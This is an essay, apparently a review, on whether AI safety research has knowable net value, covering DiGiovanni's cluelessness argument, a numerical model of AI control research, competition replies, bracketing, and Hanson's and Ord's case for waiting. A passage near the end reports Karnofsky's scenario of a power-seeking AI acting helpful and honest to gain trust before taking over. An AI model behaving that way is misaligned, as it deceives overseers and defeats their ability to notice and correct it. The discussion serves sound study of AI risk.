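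Like Mogensen, DiGiovanni counts one action as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment of probabilities. An action can pass this test even when the intervals are wide. Suppose one project is worth 1 unit more than another however the future goes, but the value of the second could be anything from 0 to 10. Their intervals overlap almost completely, yet the first is better under every assignment. So to reach his conclusion, DiGiovanni has to show that people can't tell which action is better, not just that the future is hard to predict.

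You can tell whether two options are incomparable or exactly equal by slightly improving one of them. If you think two projects are equally good and someone offers you a free coffee for choosing one, you should choose that one. But suppose the difference in value between doing a project and not doing it runs from −5 to 8. A small improvement that adds 1 changes the range to −4 to 9, and you still have no reason to choose either option. An improvement of 6 would give you a reason to do the project, because the whole range, from 1 to 14, would be above zero.

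DiGiovanni's argument doesn't require the good and bad effects of every safety project to balance exactly, though people often suspect it does. Such a balance would be an incredible coincidence, and the slightest new fact would upset it. If DiGiovanni is right, someone who learns of one more small advantage of interpretability research should be no closer to a verdict than before.

U3 is the claim that people's picture of the consequences is coarse enough to leave actions incomparable, and DiGiovanni gives two main reasons for it. The first concerns the catch-all. People come across new considerations through their interests, friends and reading, so the ones they know about are a biased sample, and nobody knows the direction of the bias. The second is that dividing the future into finer categories soon produces too many to think through. Ten yes-or-no questions about how AI develops produce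 1,024 categories, and twenty produce more than a million. A person can think through only a handful, and each of those still includes futures in which the research helps and futures in which it backfires.

### A worked example

DiGiovanni tests the argument on research into AI control, which aims to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, for instance by monitoring what they do. His model assumes that one of four kinds of future will soon become permanent: misaligned AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans take control and settle space, or something else happens. In the model, the research matters only because it changes the probability of each future. Its overall effect is the sum of those changes, each multiplied by the value of that future.

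Here is one calculation from the model, with the value of a future run by benevolent humans set first at 2.0 and then at 0.2. Only the relative sizes of the values matter.

| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value | Effect if benevolent humans = 2.0 | Effect if benevolent humans = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
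| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Total | 0 | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In both columns, the research works as intended and cuts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by two percentage points. It still does harm in the second column because a future run by benevolent humans is worth so little there. DiGiovanni allows a value as low as 0.2 because people might fix their values permanently without much reflection or be unusually stubborn about philosophy.

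The total is zero when the benevolent future is worth 1.42. If 2.0 and 0.2 were the only possibilities, the research would be worth doing for anyone who gave 2.0 a probability above about 68%. DiGiovanni would reply that nobody has grounds for choosing 68% over 50%, and that averaging the two columns hides an arbitrary choice.

The second column also depends on the assumption that a future run by misaligned AI is worth 0.7, more than three times as much as one run by benevolent humans. If the misaligned future were worth nothing, the research would have a positive effect of 0.0018 even in that column. Many people would find the assumption absurd, and they could reject that combination of numbers without giving up imprecise probabilities.

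But another pair of cases in the model doesn't need it. In these cases, the misaligned future is worth 0, the benevolent one 0.6, the malevolent one −0.1 and the catch-all 0.5. The research makes benevolent control one percentage point more likely and malevolent control half a point more likely. If it also makes misaligned control half a point less likely, the catch-all becomes one point less likely, and expected value changes by 0.006 − 0.0005 − 0.005 = +0.0005. If the research instead makes misaligned control half a point more likely, the catch-all becomes two points less likely, and expected value changes by 0.006 − 0.0005 − 0.01 = −0.0045.

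The first pair goes wrong because people know how to bring about an outcome but misjudge how good it is, and the second because they judge outcomes correctly but the research makes bad ones more likely. DiGiovanni says an intervention has to be robust in both respects. Most of the specific worries about safety research, such as faster AI development and false reassurance, are about the second kind of mistake. Someone who answered them all would still have to show that the future they were protecting was better than the alternatives.

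DiGiovanni admits that all the inputs are guesses, and with ranges this wide it isn't surprising that some combinations come out negative. So a lot depends on which combinations a reasonable person has to take seriously. In July 2026, in a session recorded in *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), someone asked him on behalf of Anthropic's AI model Claude whether that set contains every probability assignment that the evidence fails to rule out, or only those that some positive reason supports.

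The question came with a test case about a coin with a black side and a grey side, drawn from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. The coin could have any bias, but the urn is symmetrical, so the chance of grey should be exactly one half. If the set had to contain everything the evidence left open, the answer would be anything from 0% to 100%. DiGiovanni accepted one half as the answer and adopted neither of the suggested standards. He would set probabilities as other people do, and include several assignments wherever choosing one seemed arbitrary. He thinks the catch-all is unlike the urn because there are general reasons to expect it to be lopsided, such as the bias in how people discover new considerations.

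The questioner then asked how wide a spread those general reasons could justify. In the worked example, a small bias in what people notice would widen the interval slightly, but the argument needs the interval to be wide enough to include zero, and DiGiovanni's general reasons don't establish how much to widen it.

### Past reversals

History supplies some of the evidence for U3. If people have repeatedly discovered that their efforts to improve the future were doing harm, they should expect to discover it again. DiGiovanni gives several examples:

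- Warning people about superhuman AI seemed plainly good, but may have encouraged some of them to found companies to build it.
- Telling people that farmed animals are intelligent seemed likely to reduce suffering, but some people respond by eating a larger number of smaller animals.
- Faster technological progress has made people better off for centuries, but may now leave too little time to make AI safe.

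Other discoveries have reduced an intervention's expected benefits without making its direct effects harmful, and even this can turn a project from good to bad. If you persuaded a colleague to join your project because it seemed slightly better than theirs, and it turns out to be slightly worse, persuading them was a mistake. People have also kept discovering new groups of beings to worry about, each large enough to outweigh the ones before it. Someone may begin with the world's poor, move on to farmed animals and then to wild ones, and end with everyone who might live in the far future.

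The oldest example, from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), is of hypothetical people in the Middle Ages who wanted to do as much good as possible for the far future. Hastening the scientific revolution might have been the best thing they could do, but they probably wouldn't have thought of the benefits of science. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. DiGiovanni thinks people today may be in much the same position.

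In the question session, a participant named Ben disputed the recent examples. He thought the people involved had known about the risks and misjudged them. Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful, and at a conference in 2015 someone told Ben that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing more harm than good for that reason. In 2007, Brian Tomasik had written about the problem of replacing large animals with small ones. Ben added that effective altruists used to search for considerations that would overturn their priorities, but now mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016 and have added few new possibilities. Only the regular discovery of new possibilities would support the case for imprecise probabilities.

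DiGiovanni replied that many of these were cases of coarse awareness. People knew in general terms that their work might backfire, but arguably gave the risk too little weight because they hadn't pictured the specific ways it would happen.

This is plausible for the founding of AI companies. Someone could know that publicity can be dangerous without foreseeing that a reader of *Superintelligence* would start OpenAI. But the reply makes the historical argument both easier to support and weaker. People have rarely pictured in detail the risks they underestimate, so almost every bad forecast would count as evidence of unawareness. When forecasters find that they have underestimated risks in the past, they raise their estimates and continue to compare actions.

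Ben and DiGiovanni also disagreed about what counts as a reversal. Ben wanted cases in which people had been confident that something was good and later became confident that it was bad. He thought most early campaigners on AI risk had never been confident. DiGiovanni thought it was enough if people's best guess switched between good and bad, even if they were very unsure before and after, because that shows the original verdict wasn't robust. He agreed that Ben's kind of case would be the clearest evidence, and suggested that efforts to persuade people to eat less beef might qualify. Many people who cared about animals were sure these efforts were good until they learned that the people they persuaded were eating smaller animals instead.

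Campaigners in that case could count the chickens that replaced each cow, so they could find their mistake and correct it. Safety research is different because nobody can count a project's effects on the far future. The reversals on AI are changes of opinion, and the new opinions may also be wrong. This supports DiGiovanni's argument in one way, because people have no record of success to rely on. But it also means that the list of reversals doesn't measure how often people misjudge such effects. If it did, and three verdicts in ten had turned out mistaken, that would be a reason to trust present verdicts less but still act on most of them, as long as the mistakes weren't much larger than the successes.

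Another participant thought that anyone who cares about the far future should ask what people a thousand years ago were unaware of, rather than look at a movement as young as effective altruism. Alchemists are said to have discovered gunpowder while trying to make a medicine for eternal life, and they could hardly have foreseen modern war. Ben found such examples less compelling than they first appear, because research on how long the effects of historical events last generally finds weaker effects than people imagine. He agreed that a lack of recent reversals doesn't show that none are coming.

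### How much imprecision is reasonable

Greaves and MacAskill invented the medieval example but don't accept the conclusion DiGiovanni draws from it. They argue that people who know they are missing something can still use expected value. Overlooking a detail is like lacking any other information, and a decision can be reasonable without complete information. A catch-all category can stand for the possibilities nobody has thought of. The known options are also no worse just because the best ones haven't occurred to anyone.

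DiGiovanni objects to treating a possibility someone hasn't thought of like a missing fact. People who lack a fact can still list the possible outcomes, value each one, and take an average. If they haven't thought of some of the outcomes, they have no definite set of values to average. Grouping everything unknown under the label "catch-all" doesn't help them judge how good or bad it is.

Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that reasonable people's probabilities could be imprecise enough to undermine the case for work on AI risk. They make very pessimistic assumptions: the future will contain only 10<sup>14</sup> people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and careful spending of $1 billion would cut that chance by only 0.001% in relative terms. The spending would then save 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives, or 0.001 lives for every $100, which is less than bed nets save.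 They don't think a reasonable set of probability functions would include one that gives a figure this low, though they say this is less clear than the claim that nobody should adopt such a figure as their single best estimate.

Under all of these assumptions, the spending does some good. The calculation is a reply to people who think safety work helps too little to be worth the money, but DiGiovanni's complaint is that it might do harm. If the same $1 billion raised the risk by 0.001% of its size instead of lowering it, 10,000 lives would be lost. Assuming a larger future or a higher risk would multiply the harm as much as the benefit, so it can't settle which is larger.

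On harm, Greaves and MacAskill say only that it is too pessimistic to insist that safety work is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. DiGiovanni thinks success is more likely under some reasonable sets of probabilities but not under others, so he isn't making that claim. To refute him, they would have to show that no reasonable set of probabilities implies that the work does more harm than good.

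For some projects, knowing the overall effect looks impossible. An obvious example is a technique that makes a dangerous system look safe enough to release. It looks more feasible for a project such as a theorem about the limits of a training method, because the known ways it could do harm are few and small. Anyone who still thinks the theorem's overall effect is unknowable must be relying on doubts about how good possible futures would be, or on consequences that nobody has thought of.

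## Replies to the argument that nobody can know

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a week-long competition for essays answering DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 entries. The judges were Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that they awarded three prizes but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, reserved for an exceptional entry, because none of the winning essays had significantly changed their minds.

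The judges' verdict is weak evidence that the replies fail, because Mogensen and DiGiovanni had each published a defence of cluelessness, and Clifton had worked with DiGiovanni on how to act if it is correct. Their comments on particular essays are more useful, because there they identify the steps they doubt.

### Acting on a best guess

In a shortlisted essay, Michael Dickens denies U2, the claim that people have no grounds for comparing two actions when their picture of the consequences is too coarse. He thinks people should act as if they had a precise probability for every belief, even if they can't state it, and choose the action with the highest expected value. Someone considering safety research would therefore estimate its benefits and harms as well as possible, and do the research if the estimated benefits were larger.

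Dickens argues that unawareness affects every decision, even eating a sandwich, which DiGiovanni thinks people can do without worrying. Food could affect people in ways nobody has thought of, and nobody has eaten this particular sandwich before, so people rely on past cases that are only roughly similar. Dickens places dice, elections and the far future on a single scale of predictability, and finds no point on that scale where forecasts suddenly become worthless.

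DiGiovanni can accept the scale, because he rejects only comparisons that depend on arbitrary choices about missing details, and the sandwich comparison doesn't. Dickens objects that nobody has checked every way of filling in the details about the sandwich. That's true, but people have eaten billions of sandwiches and have no comparable record of steering civilisations. Dickens's argument works better for the effects of safety research over the next few years, since people can check forecasts over that period.

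He also thinks people can have good reasons they cannot state. Mathematicians, for example, often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. But their intuition has a track record because they sometimes find out later whether they were right, whereas nobody finds out whether a project improved the whole future.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a post from the week of the competition, compares cluelessness to radical scepticism about the external world. If people had to give up every conclusion they couldn't prove to a sceptic's satisfaction, they would have almost no beliefs left. DiGiovanni answers arguments of this kind by saying that nobody directly perceives that one action has better total consequences than another. People can reach that verdict only by weighing the consequences, so they shouldn't be more confident in the verdict than in the weighing.

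Dickens's essay also defends F3, the premise that unforeseen effects cancel out in expectation. He imagines that Alice has two hidden piles of objects and asks him which is heavier. He would be surprised if they weighed exactly the same, but he has no better reason to bet on one than on the other, so for him the expected difference in weight is zero. If Alice then shows him a pebble from the left pile, he thinks even this is slight evidence about which pile is heavier.

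This assumes that the effects cancel out without showing that they do. Dickens knows almost nothing about the piles, so they resemble Greaves's simple cases, but people have many different kinds of reasons for and against safety research. A commenter proposed a better test. Suppose you have several different kinds of reasons to think the left pile is heavier and several to think the right one is, and then a breeze blows a little dust from one to the other. If the dust settles your bet, you must have been treating the earlier reasons as exactly balanced, although you had no evidence that they were. DiGiovanni adds that discovering one new consequence should change your expectations about those you haven't discovered, which would upset any balance.

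DiGiovanni and Dickens disagree in the same way about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which nearly 34,000 people signed. If you can't tell whether a pause would reduce the danger, DiGiovanni thinks another 6,000 signatures shouldn't give you a view. Dickens thinks they should move you slightly if you expected fewer, though more thought about the question might easily move you back.

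One argument for best guesses, which doesn't need anything to cancel out, is that people without them can lose money through a series of permitted choices. Suppose a researcher finds two projects incomparable and has a $1,000 grant for the first. She may give up the grant and switch to the second, because $1,000 is too little to settle the comparison. Later she may switch back to the first without the grant. She was allowed to make each switch, but together they cost her $1,000. If she had a precise expected value for each project, she would have refused at least one switch. DiGiovanni answers that this argument assumes she must ignore her earlier choices when she makes each new one. A researcher who remembers the grant can refuse to switch back, so the argument isn't a strong reason to invent precise numbers. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, he finds the general arguments for always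 having determinate beliefs uncompelling, but accepts that this alone doesn't imply large changes in people's priorities.

Acting on a best guess is also more demanding than it sounds. DiGiovanni points out that anyone who accepts this approach should take account of as many strange and remote considerations as possible. In his model of AI control research, for example, they would have to put a probability on each value that a future run by benevolent humans might have.

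### Choosing at random

Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, questions U1 but also argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. DiGiovanni compares actions two at a time, but people usually have more than two options and can also toss a coin to choose among them.

In a version of Thornley's example, you know nothing about whether some claim is true, so the reasonable probabilities for it run from below 1% to above 99%. The table gives the expected number of lives saved at three of those probabilities:

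| Option | Claim 1% likely | Claim 50% likely | Claim 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if the claim is true | 1 | 50 | 99 |
| Save 100 if the claim is false | 99 | 50 | 1 |
| Save 40 for sure | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Toss a coin to choose between the two bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Save 60 for sure | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose first that you can only take one of the bets or save 40 people for sure. Neither bet is better than the sure 40 at every probability, so on DiGiovanni's standard you have no reason to prefer either bet to the sure 40. But the sure 40 is never the best option, because one of the bets always has an expected value of at least 50. If you toss a coin to choose between the bets, you can expect to save 50 people whatever the probability, so the toss is better than the sure 40 by DiGiovanni's standard.

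A sure 60, by contrast, beats the coin toss. It is the best option whenever the claim is between 40% and 60% likely, so no mixture of the bets can beat it at every probability.

This holds generally, given some technical conditions. If an option isn't the best under any reasonable assignment of probabilities, some random mixture of the others beats it under every such assignment. If an option is the only best one under at least one reasonable assignment, nothing beats it under all of them. Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose the first kind of option and permissible to choose the second. To find a permissible option, he suggests asking what probabilities you would give if you had to name numbers, then choosing whatever does best on those, which is almost the same as using ordinary expected value.

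The rule gives less support to safety research than this suggests. Suppose a project's value, compared with doing nothing, runs from −5 to 8, so that it is better than doing nothing under some assignments and worse under others. Tossing a coin between the two options gives a range of −2.5 to 4, which beats neither. The rule therefore permits a researcher either to do the project or to do nothing.

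Combining projects looks more promising, as Michael St. Jules had already suggested. Suppose one project does 8 units of good if AI develops suddenly and 5 units of harm if it develops gradually, while another does 5 units of harm in the first case and 8 units of good in the second. Doing both produces 3 units of good either way, so the pair is better than doing nothing in both cases, though neither project alone is. But this works only if the projects do harm in different circumstances, so it doesn't help with a harm they share, such as speeding up AI.

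Clifton called Thornley's argument "really neat" but had three doubts. The first is that being best under a single assignment is a very weak reason to choose an option. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one assignment and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton wouldn't let such a weak reason override other plausible moral views. Thornley replied that his rule covers only reasons based on consequences, and that a person can still give weight to other moral views.

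Clifton also doubted that people could identify the options to avoid. Thornley's example of such an option was a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Nobody could conclude just by thinking about it that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so he inferred that $5 was never the best amount. A commenter pointed out that almost any donation to any organisation fails this test. Thornley answered that extreme options, such as giving away all your money, are easier to defend because you can't give more. But he admitted that even giving everything might fail the test if you compared it with doing so a millisecond earlier or later. Another commenter noted that the three amounts might be equally good, in which case failing the test wouldn't show that $5 was worse than anything.

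The third doubt was about the coin. Before the toss, you prefer tossing to a sure 40. Once the coin has landed, you hold one of the bets, neither of which you prefer to a sure 40. Clifton thinks a good theory shouldn't require people to have such preferences. Thornley mentioned an even odder case. A lottery with a 60% chance of a sure 39 and a 20% chance of each bet has an expected value of 43.4 at every probability, so it beats the sure 40, although it will most likely leave you with 39. Thornley replied that he doesn't recommend choosing at random, only using mixtures to rule out bad options, and that anyone who rejects the mixtures must give up a principle that DiGiovanni seems to accept.

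### Degrees of preference

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, Vinding (2026) accepts that people's probabilities are imprecise but rejects the maximality rule, which requires an action to be better than the alternatives under every assignment of probabilities. Without that rule, a coarse picture of the consequences can give some grounds for preferring one action, so Vinding also denies U2.

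Vinding describes a group of beings who will be tortured for life if nothing is done. Depending on the probabilities assigned, the expected effect of an action ranges from preventing all the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Under the maximality rule, you have no reason to prefer the action to doing nothing, because a single unfavorable assignment of probabilities is enough to rule out that preference. If a little evidence then eliminates the possibility of the extra nanosecond, the rule implies that you should suddenly prefer the action outright. Vinding finds both results absurd and proposes that preferences should come in degrees.

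He offers a simple formula for cases in which neither action wins under every assignment. Take the midpoint of each action's range of expected values, and half the width of each range. The degree to which A is preferable to B is then:

(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A + half-width of B)

Suppose the value of a safety project ranges from −2 to 6, and doing nothing is worth exactly 0. The project's midpoint is 2 and its half-width is 4, while both are 0 for doing nothing, so the degree is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. This is the share of the project's range above zero (three-quarters) minus the share below zero (a quarter). It doesn't mean the project has a 50% chance of doing good. A project that ranges from −5 to 8 has a degree of about 0.23.

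Vinding proposes betting on the best-supported projects in proportion to the strength of their support. A project's near-term benefits would then always carry some weight. If they are worth 1 unit and its remote effects could be anything from −100 to 100, the total ranges from −99 to 101, and the strength of support is 0.01. He most favours research that improves people's estimates, and building up money and capable people for later. More tentatively, he mentions work on making AI systems cooperative.

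DiGiovanni mainly worries that the edges of the range are vague. If the lower edge in the example could be anywhere from −2 to −10, the degree could be anywhere from 0.5 to −0.25, and the researcher still can't tell whether to prefer the project. Vinding replies that fewer comparisons will be undecided than under maximality, and that the best-looking strategy may still be clearly better than the worst-looking one. The last claim is plausible, but it is less helpful for choosing between an ordinary safety project and doing nothing.

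A version of Vinding's own complaint about vetoes also applies to the formula. Suppose nearly every assignment puts the project between −2 and 6, but one outlier puts it at −20. The midpoint falls from 2 to −7 and the degree falls to about −0.54, so a lone outlier reverses a preference that it could only block under maximality.

Clifton found another problem, which Vinding illustrated with an example of his own. The columns in this table are four assignments of probabilities, and the background is something your choice doesn't affect, such as how well life is going in a distant galaxy:

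| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Action B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with the background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with the background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Without the background, A is preferable to B to degree 0.5. Including it makes B preferable to A to the same degree, although the difference between A and B in each column hasn't changed. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because the comparison is between expectations about the total outcome. But it would mean that whether to do a safety project could depend on a galaxy the project will never affect, which seems worse than having no verdict. Clifton suggested using the midpoint of the differences between the actions instead. That makes the background irrelevant, but it can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the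 first.

Vinding offers the formula only as an illustration, and his case for degrees doesn't depend on it. Mogensen had a more general reservation. He saw the maximality rule as answering a yes-or-no question, whether one action is at least as good as another, and was unsure what it would mean to answer that question by degrees.

### Setting aside what nobody can judge

U1 requires grounds for expecting an action's total consequences to be better. Defenders of *bracketing* reject this requirement and think you can set aside the consequences you can't judge and decide by the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this familiar idea into a theory. DiGiovanni is one of its four authors.

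They give an example with invented numbers, based on Mogensen's two charities. Malaria nets are worth 10 to one child, and a granted wish is worth 1 to another. The future is worth 50 if people don't use up the Earth's resources and −100 if they do. The chance that they will is 30% if you pay for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if you pay for the nets, because of the nets' effects on population. The expected total is therefore 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets, so you can't compare them. If you set the future aside, the nets are better, by 10 to 1. The future still matters, but it gives you no reason to favour either charity, which is different from assuming that the effects on it cancel out.

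There are two versions of the theory. In *bottom-up bracketing*, you consider each person separately, drop everyone for whom you can't tell which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. In *top-down bracketing*, you look for the largest groups of people for whom you can tell which option is better in total, and follow their verdict if they agree. Both versions favour the nets, but they disagree in this case, where the claim could have any probability at all:

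| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 10 if the claim is true | 20 if the claim is false |
| Person 3 | 10 if the claim is false | 20 if the claim is true |
| Total | 11 | 20 |

A is certainly better for person 1. A is better for person 2 only if the claim is more than two-thirds likely, and for person 3 only if it is less than one-third likely. Bottom-up bracketing drops persons 2 and 3 and selects A. Top-down bracketing selects B, because the three people together get 20 under B and 11 under A, whether or not the claim is true. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

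*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second prize with Vinding's, defends A. It argues that reasons to help come from individual people. Person 1 can object to B, while neither of the others has a settled objection to A. Mogensen answered that this depends on how you identify people. If "Twiggy" names whoever would get 20 under B, then A is certainly worse for Twiggy. DiGiovanni moved somewhat towards the bottom-up version, but doubted that the best-motivated versions would guide people's choices. Even malaria nets are good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

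Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term causes over attempts to improve the far future. A commenter on Clifton's informal account, *Bracketing cluelessness*, pointed out that this doesn't rule out safety research. If AI may soon kill the people who receive bed nets, preventing that is a near-term benefit too.

A rough calculation indicates how large the benefit of safety work could be. The highest figure in the 2018 estimate that Mogensen cites is $3,197 for each young life saved, so $1 million spent on nets would save about 313 children. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, a $1 million safety project would save as many lives in expectation by cutting the chance of catastrophe by about one in 26 million. DiGiovanni questioned this sort of case because he thinks it is hard to know whether any particular project reduces the risk at all, and because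 he expects the best work on animal welfare to do more near-term good for the money.

Bracketing would therefore settle only part of the dispute over safety research. A researcher could ignore whether a future run by humans would be better than the alternatives, which was one source of the wide range in DiGiovanni's model. She would still have to judge whether her project makes catastrophe less likely for people alive now, including through any effect on the speed of AI development or the release of dangerous systems. The theorem about the limits of a training method could pass that test if it has some realistic chance of preventing a catastrophe, but a technique that mainly makes AI agents easier to sell might not.

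The bottom-up version suits this argument better because it lets the researcher consider living people one by one and drop the future people whose prospects she can't compare. Under the top-down version, one large group might combine living people with future people who gain from the research, and another might include future people who lose by it. If the research is better for one group and worse for the other, she gets no verdict. Neither version makes clear what she should count as a separate beneficiary, since her choice may change who is born. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead of people, but Clifton doesn't think either people or regions work well.

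Both versions can also rank three options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Kollin and colleagues have a rule for sequences of choices that stops anyone from losing value by following the circle. Clifton doesn't consider the rule final, and more work is needed on when to gather information before choosing. A commenter worried that people who use bracketing would avoid high-stakes problems they don't understand, and so never learn about them. St. Jules replied that bracketing could still favour gathering the information if it would help different people from those the research might harm.

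DiGiovanni finds bracketing somewhat compelling but thinks its verdicts have less moral force than a real comparison of total consequences, since the effects it sets aside still matter. Impartial Partially replies with a case of ordinary risk. Suppose you can save someone's life, and doing so has a 50% chance of greatly helping the far future and a 50% chance of harming it just as much. Most people who reason by expected value would save the person without feeling that these remote effects made doing so less urgent. If effects that cancel in expectation don't weaken the reason to help, it is unclear why effects with no definite direction should.

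In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni applies the same idea to whole moral views. If one view can't rank two actions, it gives you no reason to object to either, so you can decide by the views that do rank them. A researcher might believe both that everyone's welfare matters, however distant they are, and that she has a special duty to protect people alive today. If she can't tell whether a safety project serves the first aim but can see that it serves the second, she has a reason to do it.

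## The argument for working on the problem later

Robin Hanson and Toby Ord both thought most AI safety research should wait. Hanson based his view on how people have kept earlier technologies under control, and Ord based his on how badly people judge distant problems.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson's post, which Overcoming Bias published on 23 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, compares AI with broad technologies such as energy and transport. He expects many competing suppliers to sell systems of similar ability at similar prices. The systems will improve gradually and replace people one task at a time. His case for waiting then runs roughly as follows:

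- H1. People have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked.
- H2. Nobody yet knows that detail for the AI systems that could do serious harm.
- H3. Money that people invest now, instead of spending it on analysis, will buy more analysis later.
- H4. AI will advance gradually among many competitors, so people can deal with most problems as they appear.
- Conclusion: apart from a small effort to keep watch, people should leave the control of future AI until they have seen how such systems do tasks where losing control would matter.

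In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson imagines a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm soon notices and replaces it. An AI that ran a whole company or army could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies. But owners and governments already guard against managers and generals who stop obeying them, and he thinks their methods mostly work. Competition protects everyone else, since a rogue army faces other armies, and people dealing with a clever AI can hire their own AI advisers. If a failure hurts bystanders, as when an AI crashes a plane, liability insurance can cover their losses.

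Insurance only works for harms that somebody can pay for afterwards. No insurer could compensate anyone for a catastrophe that killed everybody, so Hanson has to rely on competition and on people noticing trouble in time to guard against the worst outcomes.

The argument that money invested now will pay for more research later is weaker than it was in 2014, when Ord noted that ordinary investments would pay for about twice as much labour after two or three decades. At 3% a year above inflation, money doubles in about 23 years but grows by only 9% in three years. That growth is too small to matter to anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, so they would have to justify waiting by the better knowledge it brings.

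Wei Dai made a different objection in an online exchange with Hanson. A funder can save money for later, but a researcher who does no alignment work this year doesn't create more alignment researchers for later. Dai also expected plenty of money to arrive once the danger was obvious, and thought it would be hard to use that money to produce qualified researchers. Hanson answered that people must be able to shift some resource from now to later, whether money or talent, or there would be nothing to debate. That is true, but talent may be harder to save than money.

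### How much depends on gradual progress

In 2017 Hanson asked what would make it worthwhile for society to work on AI risk so early. His main answer was a scenario called "foom", which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated for years. A small team finds a big improvement to the design of its AI. The improved system helps the team find several more, and within hours or months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Law, competition and politics can no longer restrain it, so the outcome depends on whether its original design was safe. Hanson accepted that if this might happen soon, it would make more sense for everyone to worry about control now.

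Foom requires one small team to outpace everybody else, including every other AI team. Someone can therefore expect machines to become much smarter than people soon, and a world full of such machines to grow very fast, without thinking foom is likely. Hanson doubts that one team would get so far ahead, because innovations that look large within a narrow field tend to average out across a broad one, and "mental tasks" is a broader field than energy or transport. A few insights that put one team far ahead at mental tasks in general would be unlike almost anything in the history of technology.

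Hanson's argument for waiting fails if AI progress is not gradual, as he recognises. In that case, research might still be far more productive once people knew the details of the dangerous system, but that system would take over before anyone had time to study it. Hanson is puzzled that many experts reject Yudkowsky's scenario and still treat AI risk as urgent. He asks why, without that scenario, "early efforts at AI control design" would be especially valuable.

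One answer is that people could also lose control gradually. AI systems might push people aside over several years, while the profits from using them keep everyone from stopping. That might not be enough time to solve the alignment problem from scratch.

Another objection is that gradual progress helps only if people can see the problem. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Holden Karnofsky suggested that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing suspicious, and to be helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of most of the world's software and much else. The owners of Hanson's taxi scheduler can see the problem because it does its job badly. An AI that did its job well in order to gain trust would give its owners no reason to replace it, however slowly its abilities grew.

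Hanson doesn't object to small groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios, and he thinks a few people should track any problem that will eventually need solving and warn the others when it is close. He complains that so many of those who care about the far future treat foom as the default.

This makes the dispute partly about whose warnings to believe. When Dai suggested that the warning signs had already appeared, Hanson replied that AGI wasn't remotely close and that people in most fields say their own field needs more money. He is right to allow for self-interest. But the people watching for the problem will nearly always work in the field, and there is little point in having them watch if nobody believes them because they work in it.

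### Nearsightedness

Ord argues that the further away a threat is in time, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is, and what would stop it. He compares this to being nearsighted. This reason for waiting doesn't depend on AI resembling earlier technologies.

He imagines a woman who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later discover that AI was not the greatest danger, or that she worked on an unimportant part of it. Mainstream AI researchers may have been about to solve the same problem, or regulation may have been a better solution. She did nothing foolish, but she risked bad luck that she could have avoided by waiting. She may also have spent years on something that later tools would have made easy.

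Fairly modest doubts, multiplied together, can produce a figure as low as Ord's guess of less than a tenth for specific research done in 2014. Suppose, for illustration, that an early project has a 50% chance of addressing the right risk, a 60% chance of using a workable approach if it does, and a 60% chance of producing something that others would not have produced anyway. If the lack of tools also makes the work half as productive, its value relative to later work is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%.

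The argument weakens as AI gets closer. If the four figures in the same calculation rise to 90%, 70%, 60% and 80%, present work is worth about 30% as much as later work. Ord was writing about a danger he expected in 25 to 35 years, so his figure of one tenth is not an estimate for 2026.

### What became of the early research

Ord and Hanson both predict that AI safety research from the 2010s should look mostly wasted today. People who worked in the field then have described what happened to that research.

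The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concentrated on theory. Its researchers studied how an ideal agent should make decisions, how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and how programs that can read each other's code might prove that cooperating is safe. An early contributor to the work on cooperating programs now sees little connection between this theory and the AI systems that companies are developing, but values it as mathematics and philosophy. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that the theory could still help align AI systems built from neural networks. So far, it has played almost no part in how developers train these systems.

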